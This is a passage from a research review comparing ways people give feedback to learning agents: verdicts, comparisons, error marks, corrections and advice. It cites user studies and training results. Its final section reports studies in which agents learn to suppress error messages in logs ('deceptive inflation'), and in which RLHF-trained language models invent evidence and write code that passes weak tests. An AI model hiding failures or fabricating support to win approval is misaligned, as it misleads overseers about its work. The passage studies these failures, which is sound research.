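| Time to answer | *F* = 28.8 | *F* = 166.3 | Selecting a part took longest in both domains; in the lander game, comparing took longer than flying or giving a verdict |
| Confidence in each answer | χ² = 49.2 | χ² = 102.9 | Higher for demonstrations and verdicts than for comparisons and selecting a part |
| Frustration | χ² = 27.1 | χ² = 50.9 | Highest for selecting a part |
| Needless complexity | χ² = 41.7 | χ² = 69.3 | Highest for selecting a part |
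| Ease of use | χ² = 33.1 | χ² = 54.2 | Lowest for selecting a part |
| Confidence with the method overall | χ² = 28.7 | χ² = 55.6 | Lowest for selecting a part |
| Reaction to the pink circle | *F* = 6.6 | *F* = 20.0 | Lander: slower when flying than when giving a verdict; captions: fastest when selecting a part |

The statistics measure how clearly the four methods differed, and every row is significant at *p* < 0.001. In both domains, people also rated selecting a part as more mentally demanding than each of the other methods. In the lander game, they rated comparing as more demanding than giving a verdict. (The overall statistics printed for these ratings are close to zero, which would mean no difference. They are probably *p*-values printed in the wrong place.)

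Giving a verdict was among the easiest methods and selecting a part was the hardest, though both are critiques in the sense used here. So the burden seems to come from locating the good or bad part. For the eight-step coffee run, a verdict has two possible answers, while there are 36 continuous stretches to select from. People found demonstration easy even though it offers far more options than any other method, contrary to Koppol and colleagues' expectation that more options would make a method harder. The researchers suggest that someone flying the lander doesn't consider every possible flight. Someone looking for the best part of a flight may have to compare it with all the other parts.

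Judging was not clearly easier than doing in the lander game, which was short and had a simple keyboard control. Flying and giving a verdict did not differ significantly in rated effort, time or confidence. People reacted to the circle more slowly while flying, which suggests that judging was easier, but when they ranked the methods, flying came first and the verdict third. For captions, the verdict came first. The Wargus players, who found five soldiers nearly impossible to control in real time, would probably have ranked the methods differently from the lander players.

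In the captioning task, people reacted fastest during the method they rated hardest, so the reaction times contradict the ratings. Koppol and colleagues point out that people spent longer on the harder questions, which gave them more opportunities to respond to the circle. The study also did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether an agent could learn from them, which is a more serious limitation.

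With their slider, people also had to pick the single best part of a run, whereas in Cui and Niekum's interface the critic labels every piece. Labelling every piece might be easier, because the critic needn't rank the good parts, or harder, because there are more decisions. Either way, the study casts doubt on Cui and Niekum's assumption that a cut takes no more effort than a demonstrated action.

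### Finding the mistake in a long log

Lander videos are short, but a language-model agent can leave a log of dozens of turns, and finding the mistake in it can be skilled work. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators looked for the decisive error in failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, and each was still uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels. If an agent had searched the web and found nothing, they had to visit the same websites to check whether the information was there. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the annotators had to decide which mistake was serious enough to have caused the failure.

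Annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started from an automatic assessment of which claims in the agent's answer were wrong, then read the run step by step. They still had to discuss some cases until they agreed, for example when an error could have come from either the agent's reasoning or an uninformative reply from a tool.

A hurried critic is likely to blame the last thing that visibly went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this confuses detecting a failure with finding its cause. If the coffee robot grips the cup loosely in step 1 and the cup slips in step 7, the person sees the fault in step 7. Marking step 7 "bad" would teach the robot to change a movement that may have been fine.

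### Comments may cost less than they seem to

Writing a comment lets people decide how precise to be, though it looks like more work than pressing a button. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested this in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, with the task divided into phases, and said or typed what they thought. They also expressed their preferences by filling in a questionnaire and by choosing between pairs of robot settings.

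The comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes 10 seconds for the questionnaire, and ranged from 4 to 226 words. People still rated the comments as less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments. The researchers attribute this difference to one participant who had come straight from the comparisons and was exhausted.

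The comparisons were much worse on every measure of workload. A full set had 153 pairs, and participants had finished about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, the whole set would have taken nearly two hours. This was a demanding version of the method, since an algorithm that chose informative pairs would need fewer. Shankar and colleagues think even that version would be too demanding for their participants.

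*PrioriTouch* (2025) found a similar preference among 11 people without disabilities who felt a robot arm press against their own arm or abdomen. Ten of them preferred describing what they felt to setting magnitudes, and describing was significantly less demanding. But the descriptions were less precise, so the software in both projects had to interpret more.

### Good-or-bad feedback against advice

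People who find it hard to locate a fault might find it easier to tell the agent what to do. Two user studies compare critiquing with giving advice, and in both, people preferred giving advice or did better at it. Both studies used real-time feedback rather than critiques of completed behaviour.

In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent learned by policy shaping from spoken praise and criticism, which people could phrase however they liked. The other took the commands up, down, left and right. It obeyed each command at once, kept following it for several steps, and followed it again whenever it returned to the same place.

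People found the advice agent less frustrating (*p* = 0.005) and more intelligent. They also thought it responded faster, made clearer use of their input and did the task better. The agent earned more reward and took less time to train. The number of inputs did not differ significantly between agents (*p* = 0.26), so these results weren't simply due to people giving the advice agent more input.

However, the comparison does not isolate the kind of feedback. A choice among four directions carries up to two bits of information and a good-or-bad signal at most one, and each piece of advice here also covered several steps. The critiques went through speech recognition and then software trained on film reviews, which classified them as positive or negative, whereas the advice agent had to recognise only four words. The advice agent also did what it was told, while the critique agent used policy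 shaping, which only made praised actions more likely. According to Krening and Feigh, people's frustration depended largely on whether they felt powerless, whether the agent acted on their instructions immediately, and whether they could understand its choices.

*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier et al., 2021) provides evidence that the way an agent responds to feedback affects how frustrating it is to train, even when people give the feedback in the same way. Across two experiments, 54 participants each trained four versions of an agent, all of which took advice through the arrow keys. The version that followed advice only 60% of the time was by far the most frustrating. Some of the frustration with the critique agent may therefore have come from its unpredictability, and a critique agent that responded reliably might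 have done better.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) examined the quality of people's advice. Twenty students taught an agent the Mountain Car task, ten by approving or disapproving of its last action and ten by telling it to go left or right next. They had half a second per step and could stop whenever they liked.

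The students who recommended actions were about twice as accurate. They also gave input on more than twice as many steps (*p* = 0.037) and responded to almost twice as large a share of their opportunities (*p* = 0.11). The last difference counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. That threshold is exactly the *p*-value of their finding that the advice group thought the agent followed them better. The difference in accuracy does not depend on the threshold.

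Bignold and colleagues think delay is the main reason for the gap. The best strategy in Mountain Car is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel, so "right" is usually still correct if it arrives a step late, but a late "good" is applied to a different action. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random among left, right and no acceleration, and only one is correct. A perfect judge who is always one step late will be right only when two successive actions are both correct or both wrong, which happens (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 56% of the time. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, since wrong recommendations were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the correct direction changes, while wrong evaluations were scattered everywhere.

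The researchers had also explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. That removes the main advantage of evaluation, which is that a person can judge a result without knowing how to achieve it.

### What changes when the run is over

The difference in accuracy should be much smaller for critiques of finished runs, because each mark stays attached to the action it refers to. Other advantages of advice don't depend on timing. For example, "go left" gives the agent more information than "bad". Recordings may even make the frustration worse, because an agent that learns only between runs can't respond at once. The Wargus users were judging recordings when they became frustrated with practice sessions that seemed to undo their critiques.

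People also tire of giving any kind of feedback. In Srivastava's experiment without penalties, participants gave less advice to most of the agents they met in the second half. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who were repeatedly questioned by a learning agent reported that they would "turn their brain off". People who critique recorded runs can take breaks, but they may also skip to the end.

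### Praise and silence

People who give good-or-bad feedback tend to praise more than they criticise. Bignold and colleagues trace this finding to studies by Thomaz and Breazeal and by Knox and Stone, and they saw the same tendency in Mountain Car. On average, 66% of the evaluations there were positive, with individual students ranging from 57% to 100%.

Bignold and colleagues count any share of praise above 50% as bias, but an agent that acts well 66% of the time deserves 66% praise. The praise probably is excessive here, because an untrained agent chooses well much less often than that. People may call mediocre actions good, or they may speak up more readily when they are pleased. Bignold and colleagues favour the second explanation.

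If people are generous, an algorithm should discount their praise, but if they comment mainly on what they like, their praise may be accurate and their silence may indicate disapproval. Cederborg's Pac-Man agent learned faster when it treated silence as "good", but it learned from recordings of mostly good play, whereas the Mountain Car agent started as a beginner.

### A standard that moves with the agent

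As the virtual-dog experiment showed, people also judge an action against what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues describe such scores with the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

*V* is the agent's expected return under its current policy *π*, and *Q* is its expected return if it first takes action *a* and then follows *π*. The score is positive if the action is better than usual, and it shrinks to zero as the agent adopts the action.

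Such scores steer the agent towards the next improvement and let the teacher stop praising what it has already learned. But an algorithm that treats them as a fixed reward will make mistakes. Suppose the coffee robot normally goes straight over the laptop, a route worth 0 to the person. Passing over the laptop's edge is worth 5, and going all the way around is worth 10. The person scores each run by how much better it is than the robot's usual route, and gets used to a new route after one run. The algorithm averages the scores for each route and usually picks the route with the highest average, but in run 3 it tries a new one.

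| Run | Route | Person's score | Average, over the edge | Average, all the way around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the edge | +5 | 5 | – |
| 2 | Over the edge | 0 | 2.5 | – |
| 3 | All the way around | +5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | All the way around | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | All the way around | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | Over the edge | −5 | 0 | 1.7 |

In run 6 the robot returns to the worse route, although nobody has criticised the better one. The zeros in runs 4 and 5 meant "as expected", but the algorithm treated them as low rewards. An algorithm that treats the scores as advantages would make a route more likely after a positive score and leave the policy unchanged after a zero, so the robot would keep going around. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on this principle.

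They also produced the failure on a real robot with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats human feedback as examples of a reward function. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it then moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and lowered the algorithm's estimate of how good staying still was. The researchers designed this scenario to expose the problem, but a trainer could accidentally cause it by giving less praise.

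People's standards can also shift when they critique finished runs. A person might mark the route over the laptop's edge as good in the first week, because it is an improvement, and as bad in the third. Those marks contradict each other under the model in Cui and Niekum's ARC, which counts only the best actions as good. The dog experiment doesn't establish how far standards shift when people review whole recordings, because it collected a score after every step.

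Expectations also affect whether people react at all. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they thought it was about to fail. The robot was heading for success in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

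People failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes, but only 2.8% of the competent one's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and overlook its mistakes. They suggest that people instead hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People made these corrections in real time, but they still had to judge the robot's behaviour to decide whether to step in.

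These rates imply that about 26% of the incompetent robot's attempts that people did not critique were failures, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. Silence would then be a much less reliable sign of approval for the incompetent robot. The paper gives 4.1% and 7.1% for the same quantities and advises more caution about silence with a competent robot, but those figures don't fit its own error rates.

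## How well agents learn from critiques compared with other feedback

Researchers who compare critiques with another kind of feedback have to match the two on the number of labels, the minutes of human work or the amount of information. Their choice can change which kind of feedback performs better.

### What to hold equal

Suppose a person watches short clips of the coffee robot and either calls each one good or bad, or picks the better of two. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, timed people at both jobs and counted 14 verdicts or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Assume that 85% of the verdicts and 90% of the comparisons are right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a label that is wrong with probability *e* carries this many bits of information:

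$$I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

| Held equal | Verdicts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.39 bits | 0.53 bits |
| One minute of work | 5.5 bits | 4.6 bits |
| One clip watched | 0.39 bits | 0.27 bits |

Comparisons give more information per label, but verdicts give more per minute and per clip. If only 80% of the verdicts are right, they give 3.9 bits per minute, which is less than comparisons give. The kind of information also differs, since a verdict concerns whether a clip was good enough and a comparison concerns which clip was better. Even equal amounts of information may not be equally useful to the algorithm.

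How much feedback reveals also depends on how reliably people give it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who ranged from nearly random to nearly perfect. Demonstrations revealed more about the reward function than comparisons when the simulated people were reliable, but less when they made many mistakes. A simulation with perfect teachers can therefore favour a kind of feedback that real people give badly. The same problem applies to critiques, although the study did not test them.

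*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compared a method that learned from simulated ratings with three that learned from simulated comparisons, using the same number of labels for each. The ratings method matched or beat the others in all six movement tasks, and its agents finished with significantly higher returns in four. The paper notes that a person would have to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons. However, each rating carried more information than a comparison because it could take several values instead of two. The methods also chose their clips differently, so it is hard to attribute the results to the ratings alone.

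### Half an hour with each method

To hold human time equal, White and colleagues had 20 people each spend 30 minutes judging clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds and showed a simulated cheetah learning to run, a swimmer learning to swim or a hopper learning to do a backflip.

Agents trained on verdicts did about as well as agents trained on comparisons in the cheetah task, and at least as well in the swimming task. Both methods produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the best backflip learned from verdicts looked more like what they wanted. They also report that verdicts consistently worked better than comparisons for the three most successful participants in the cheetah and swimming tasks, but this is weak evidence because those participants were picked out afterwards. Participants found comparisons more demanding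 and discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

The verdicts in White's study may have saved time because there were only two buttons, not because people judged one thing at a time. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) found that crowd workers were faster at comparing than at giving numeric scores in all seven tasks. More options can still be worth the extra effort. When one of White's co-authors rated the cheetah on scales of different lengths, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight.

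Shah and colleagues also worked out how many labels each method needs to estimate the quality of *d* items. With *n* labels and noise *σ*, the total squared error of the best estimates is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d^2}{n}$$

for scores and well-chosen comparisons alike. If scores are twice as noisy as comparisons, a researcher therefore needs four times as many of them, however many items there are. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that scores often were much noisier. The formula applies to ranking a fixed list, though, and an agent has to use what it learns on behaviour that nobody has scored.

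### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more kinds of feedback than any of these studies, but simulated all of them. They used ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. From agents at different stages of training they took 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, and generated six kinds of feedback:

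- ratings from 1 to 10, based on each segment's true return
- comparisons, in which the segment with the higher return wins
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, which pair a segment with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions
- descriptive comparisons, which state which of two clusters has the higher reward

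Ratings are the kind of feedback closest to critique, and they resemble overall verdicts on short runs. The researchers fitted a reward function to each kind of feedback and trained new agents with that function.

With perfect feedback, some of these agents matched the experts in three environments. In others, such as the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. The two descriptive kinds of feedback usually worked best, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice, had no general advantage.

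The success of descriptions matters little in practice for human critics, who would have to score an average of many joint angles and forces that no one can easily picture. The same number of labels also takes much more work for some kinds of feedback than for others. At the speed of White's participants, 10,000 good-or-bad verdicts would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19, and a ten-point rating would probably take longer than a verdict. Few people could demonstrate how to run a simulated humanoid even once.

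Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. Reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. Reward functions learned from demonstrations started out less accurate but changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially when the feedback was corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. The errors were random, so the test doesn't cover how people's standards shift as an agent improves.

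A more accurate reward function didn't reliably produce a better agent. In the ant task, the learned rewards followed the true ones closely, but the agents performed poorly. In the humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that matched the true ones less well. One likely reason is that the researchers measured accuracy on recorded behaviour, which doesn't reveal every error that an agent in training can exploit. A reward function can also get the size of the rewards wrong and still favour the right actions. To find out which type of feedback works best, researchers therefore have to train agents on each type, not just test the accuracy of the reward function.

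### Marking errors or correcting them

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) directly compares human critiques with human corrections of machine translations. Ten people, most of them translation students, worked on TED talks translated from English into German. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences and corrected another 100. For a further 100, they could choose which to do.

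Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. (The paper's conclusion speaks of several orders of magnitude, which its measurements don't support.) The researchers then trained the translation model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. From corrections it learned to imitate the new text. From marks it learned to make unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely, by maximising

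$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the English sentence, *y*ₜ is a word or word fragment of the translation, and *δ*ₜ is 0.5 if it was unmarked and −0.5 if it was marked.

The table compares the results with independent human translations. TER measures how much editing a translation needs to match the human one, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure similarity, so higher is better.

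| Training | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks reduced to one score per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

On the same number of sentences, marks did as well as corrections on two measures and slightly worse on the third. A fifth of the corrections took roughly as much work as all the marks, and for that same effort, marks did better on two measures and equally well on the third. Marks did better per hour only after about five and a half hours of annotation in total.

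All the gains were small. Three bilingual raters judged 43% of the changed translations better and 36% worse after training on marks, and 49% better and 35% worse after training on corrections.

The position of the marks within each sentence also mattered less than one might expect. Replacing the marks with the share of words marked in each sentence made the results only slightly worse, although someone still had to mark the words to produce that share. So when finer labels help, it may not be because they solve the credit assignment problem.

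People were less consistent when marking errors than when correcting them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on how much of a sentence was wrong was 0.20 when marking and 0.54 when correcting. But when correcting, people also rewrote translations that were already fine. They left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, compared with 26% when marking. People could not use marks to show that a word was missing. When given the choice, they marked 62% of the sentences, although six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting.

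### Marked errors or preferences between answers

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared marking errors in an answer with stating preferences between answers. Workers read answers to factual questions alongside the passages the answers should rely on. In one task, they marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false statements and missing information in a single answer. In the other, the same group of workers compared four answers in pairs, making six comparisons per question. Each task took about six minutes per question.

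The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, and a single reward model on the preferences. They then used the error reward models to train one copy of T5-large, a small, older language model, and the preference reward model to train another. Workers judged the results on 200 new questions. The model trained on marks made fewer relevance and factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Training on preferences reduced factual errors but made irrelevant and repetitive text more common than before.

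Overall quality is the fairest measure because the preferences were about it. On this measure, the model trained on marks won 61 times, lost 49 times and tied 90 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study therefore shows clearer improvements on the faults that workers had marked than in people's judgments of overall quality.

It is also unclear whether the benefit came from locating the errors or from sorting them by type. Wu and colleagues tested location separately by training GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. An automatic scorer rated either the toxicity of the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. Toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text scores and to 0.081 with sentence scores. This contrasts with the translation results, but none of these scores came from people.

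### Comparing two runs or judging one

The main argument for comparisons is that people apply a more consistent standard when they can see both options. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert judges of aesthetic quality rated items singly or compared them in pairs. The correlation between one judge's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 with single ratings and from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons. On the five-point rating scale, the judges' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. An algorithm that pools these ratings therefore has to distinguish bad items from strict judges.

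Comparisons avoid this problem, but they need two runs similar enough to compare, and they give the person no way to say that both were bad. If the coffee robot spills on the laptop in one run and on the exam papers in the other, the person can choose one or declare a tie, but neither answer shows that the robot should do something else.

Verdicts can also imply many comparisons. If a person calls 15 clips good and 15 bad, each good clip ranks above each bad one, which gives 225 ordered pairs from 30 judgements. This works only if the person's standard stayed the same, and it gives no order among the 15 good clips. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to learn roughly what is good and then using comparisons to refine the result.

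Language models can also learn directly from unpaired verdicts. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only answers that someone has labelled good or bad. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its purpose was to avoid the need for paired preferences, which can be scarce and expensive. For each answer *y*, KTO minimises

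$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\left(\beta(r(y)-z_0)\right)\right] & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta(r(y)-z_0)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad} \end{cases}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, *z*₀ is a baseline, *σ* is the logistic curve and *β* sets its steepness. Training raises *r* for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The weights *λ* can compensate when one label is much rarer than the other.

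*SLIME* (2026) reports that KTO has matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs, but such results don't necessarily involve human verdicts. For example, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) made unpaired data for KTO by splitting each pair of answers. The losing answer in a pair may still be good, and a person judging it alone might have approved of it. Data made this way can test the algorithm, but it lacks the shifting standards that make real verdicts hard to learn from.

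Recent studies with human participants address related questions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compared two learning algorithms using only ratings from eight participants. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent equal time comparing runs in pairs and in groups. Agents trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 with the pairwise one, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Both interfaces collected comparisons, so a large difference in results can come from the interface alone. If a study gave critics a polished interface and showed everyone else two videos side by side, researchers could easily mistake the interface's effect for an advantage of critiques.

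### The results side by side

The table lists experiments that compared training a system on critiques, or on closely related feedback, with training it on an alternative. A dash means that the resources used by the two methods had no common unit. Simulated and model critics take no human time per label, so their results can't show which method makes the best use of human time.

| Study | Feedback compared | Who gave the critique | Task | Unit of cost | Result |
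|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judah and colleagues | Marked actions plus practice; practice alone | People | Wargus battles | Practice battles, 100 against 500 | Marks better in all four replays |
| Cederborg and colleagues | Marked moves plus reward; reward alone | People | Pac-Man | 1,000 games | 462 and 413 points against 426 and 354 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Step labels; final-answer labels | People | School mathematics | – | 14.1% against 14.8% wrong answers |
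| Lightman and colleagues | Step labels; final-answer labels | People, then a model | Competition mathematics | Same solutions, with the model critic only | Step labels better |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Error marks; corrections | People | Translation | Sentences, then effort | About equal per sentence; marks better at equal effort |
| White and colleagues | Verdicts; comparisons | People | Simulated movement | 30 minutes each | Verdicts equal or better |
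| Wu and colleagues | Error marks; preferences | People | Answering questions | About 6 minutes a question | Fewer errors with marks; overall, 61 wins and 49 losses |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Written critiques; human summaries | People | Summarization | Number of posts | About equal |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Written critiques; comparisons | People | Summarization | Number of posts | Comparisons better, but with 64 samples per post |
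| Chen and colleagues | Refinements from critiques; human repairs | People | Short programs | Same 78 tasks | 36% against 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | Comments; comparisons | People | Robot arm | 20 answers each | Comments better and slightly faster |
| Cao and colleagues | Imitation weighted by a model trained on marks; plain imitation | People, through the model | Robot assembly | Same 12 runs per task | 9 and 8 successes in 12 against 6 and 5 |
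| Knox and colleagues | Real-time feedback; demonstrations | People | Pole balancing, Mountain Car | One session each | Demonstrations better |
| Krening and Feigh | Real-time praise and criticism; advice | People | Simulated rescue | Similar numbers of inputs | Advice better |
| Cui and Niekum | Marked segments; correct actions | Simulation | Grids | Queries, then labelling effort | Correct actions ahead early per query; marks ahead per effort |
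| Metz and colleagues | Ratings; five other kinds | Simulation | Ten environments | 10,000 labels | Descriptions usually best |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* | Ratings; comparisons | Simulation | Six movement tasks | Number of labels | Ratings equal or better |
| Zeng and colleagues | Critiques with corrected actions; corrected actions alone | Model | Customer service, shopping | Same annotated runs | 59.5% against 51.2% |
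| Zeng and colleagues | Critiques with corrected actions; expert runs | Model | Customer service, shopping | Same tasks | Critiques far better at shopping; mixed at customer service |
| *CAST* | Successful runs with critiques; without | Model | Online shop service | – | 26.1% against 27.6% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Human takeovers with marked segments; without | Model | Robot control | Same takeover data | Gain 1.5 to 3 times as large with marks |
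| Song and colleagues | Written critiques plus reward; reward alone | Model | Puzzles, mathematics, stories | – | Critiques better on all five tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Written critiques plus reward; reward alone | Model | Chat and writing | Training steps | Same level in under half the steps |
| Hong and colleagues | Self-written critiques; standard reinforcement learning | Model | Retail service | – | 42% against 32%; larger model, 56% against 52% |
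| Wan and colleagues | Run and step scores; rule-based outcome check | Model | Computer use | – | Scores better by 3.3 points |

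## When the human misjudges a finished run

People tend to praise too readily and to change their standards as an agent improves, but even a critic who does neither can misjudge a run because they may not know everything that happened. An agent trained on mistaken verdicts learns whatever earned approval, including the faults the critic missed.

### Hidden, delayed and hard-to-follow faults

Some faults don't appear in the record. If the coffee robot's only camera faces forwards, it won't show a drop falling from the back of the cup onto the laptop, so the person sees the coffee arrive and marks every step good.

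Other faults have consequences that appear after the critique. The robot might set a hot cup down on a varnished desk. The recording shows where the cup went, but the white ring forms an hour later.

A critic can also miss a fault that is in plain view because the run is too long or technical to follow. The computer-use runs in *OSReward* have up to 100 steps, and failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones, so the runs with the most faults to find also take the most work to review. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people need about two hours to annotate one agent's attempt at a programming task from the SWE-bench benchmark.

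A fuller record exposes hidden faults, but it does nothing for delayed ones, and it makes a long run even longer to review.

### How hiding an error earns approval

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an agent learns from a person who sees only part of what it did. In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can now try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

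The user judges the agent from a log. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. The user dislikes hiding errors this way, so a hidden failure scores one point lower than a visible one.

A person who reads a log with no mention of CUDA has to guess what happened. If they believe with probability *q* that it conceals a failure, the run appears to be worth

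$$G_{\text{obs}} = q\,(1 - 5 - 1) + (1-q)\cdot 1 = 1 - 6q$$

An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever *q* is below 5/6, so the person would have to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up before the trick stopped paying. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time and that *q* is 0.5:

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
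|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on the person's judgements produces the agent that hides errors, as Lang and colleagues found when they simulated the example. They call this behaviour deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious person causes a different problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, because trying is worth −2.5 on average. But someone who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure will judge stopping to be worth −4.4. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, and lets the person see it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that when the best-looking policy is not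 actually the best, it must show at least one of these two faults, provided that the same situation always looks the same to the person.

Their analysis covers comparisons between runs, but a person who judges one run at a time relies on the same log. Telling the learning algorithm exactly what the person saw and believed is not always enough. In four simulated cases, this led to the best policy three times, once by luck according to the researchers, and failed in the case in the table. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't learn from any amount of feedback that the user values the two differently. Here it would be simpler to keep a log that the agent can't alter.

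### Training an agent to look right

In Lang's example, the agent learns to deceive people whose beliefs the researchers made up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a language model against a reward model that imitates people's judgements.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the second model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, which imitated the simple checks people had run in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer,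 and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

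People approved of the outputs more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics that one reader cited as a reason to agree.

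A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

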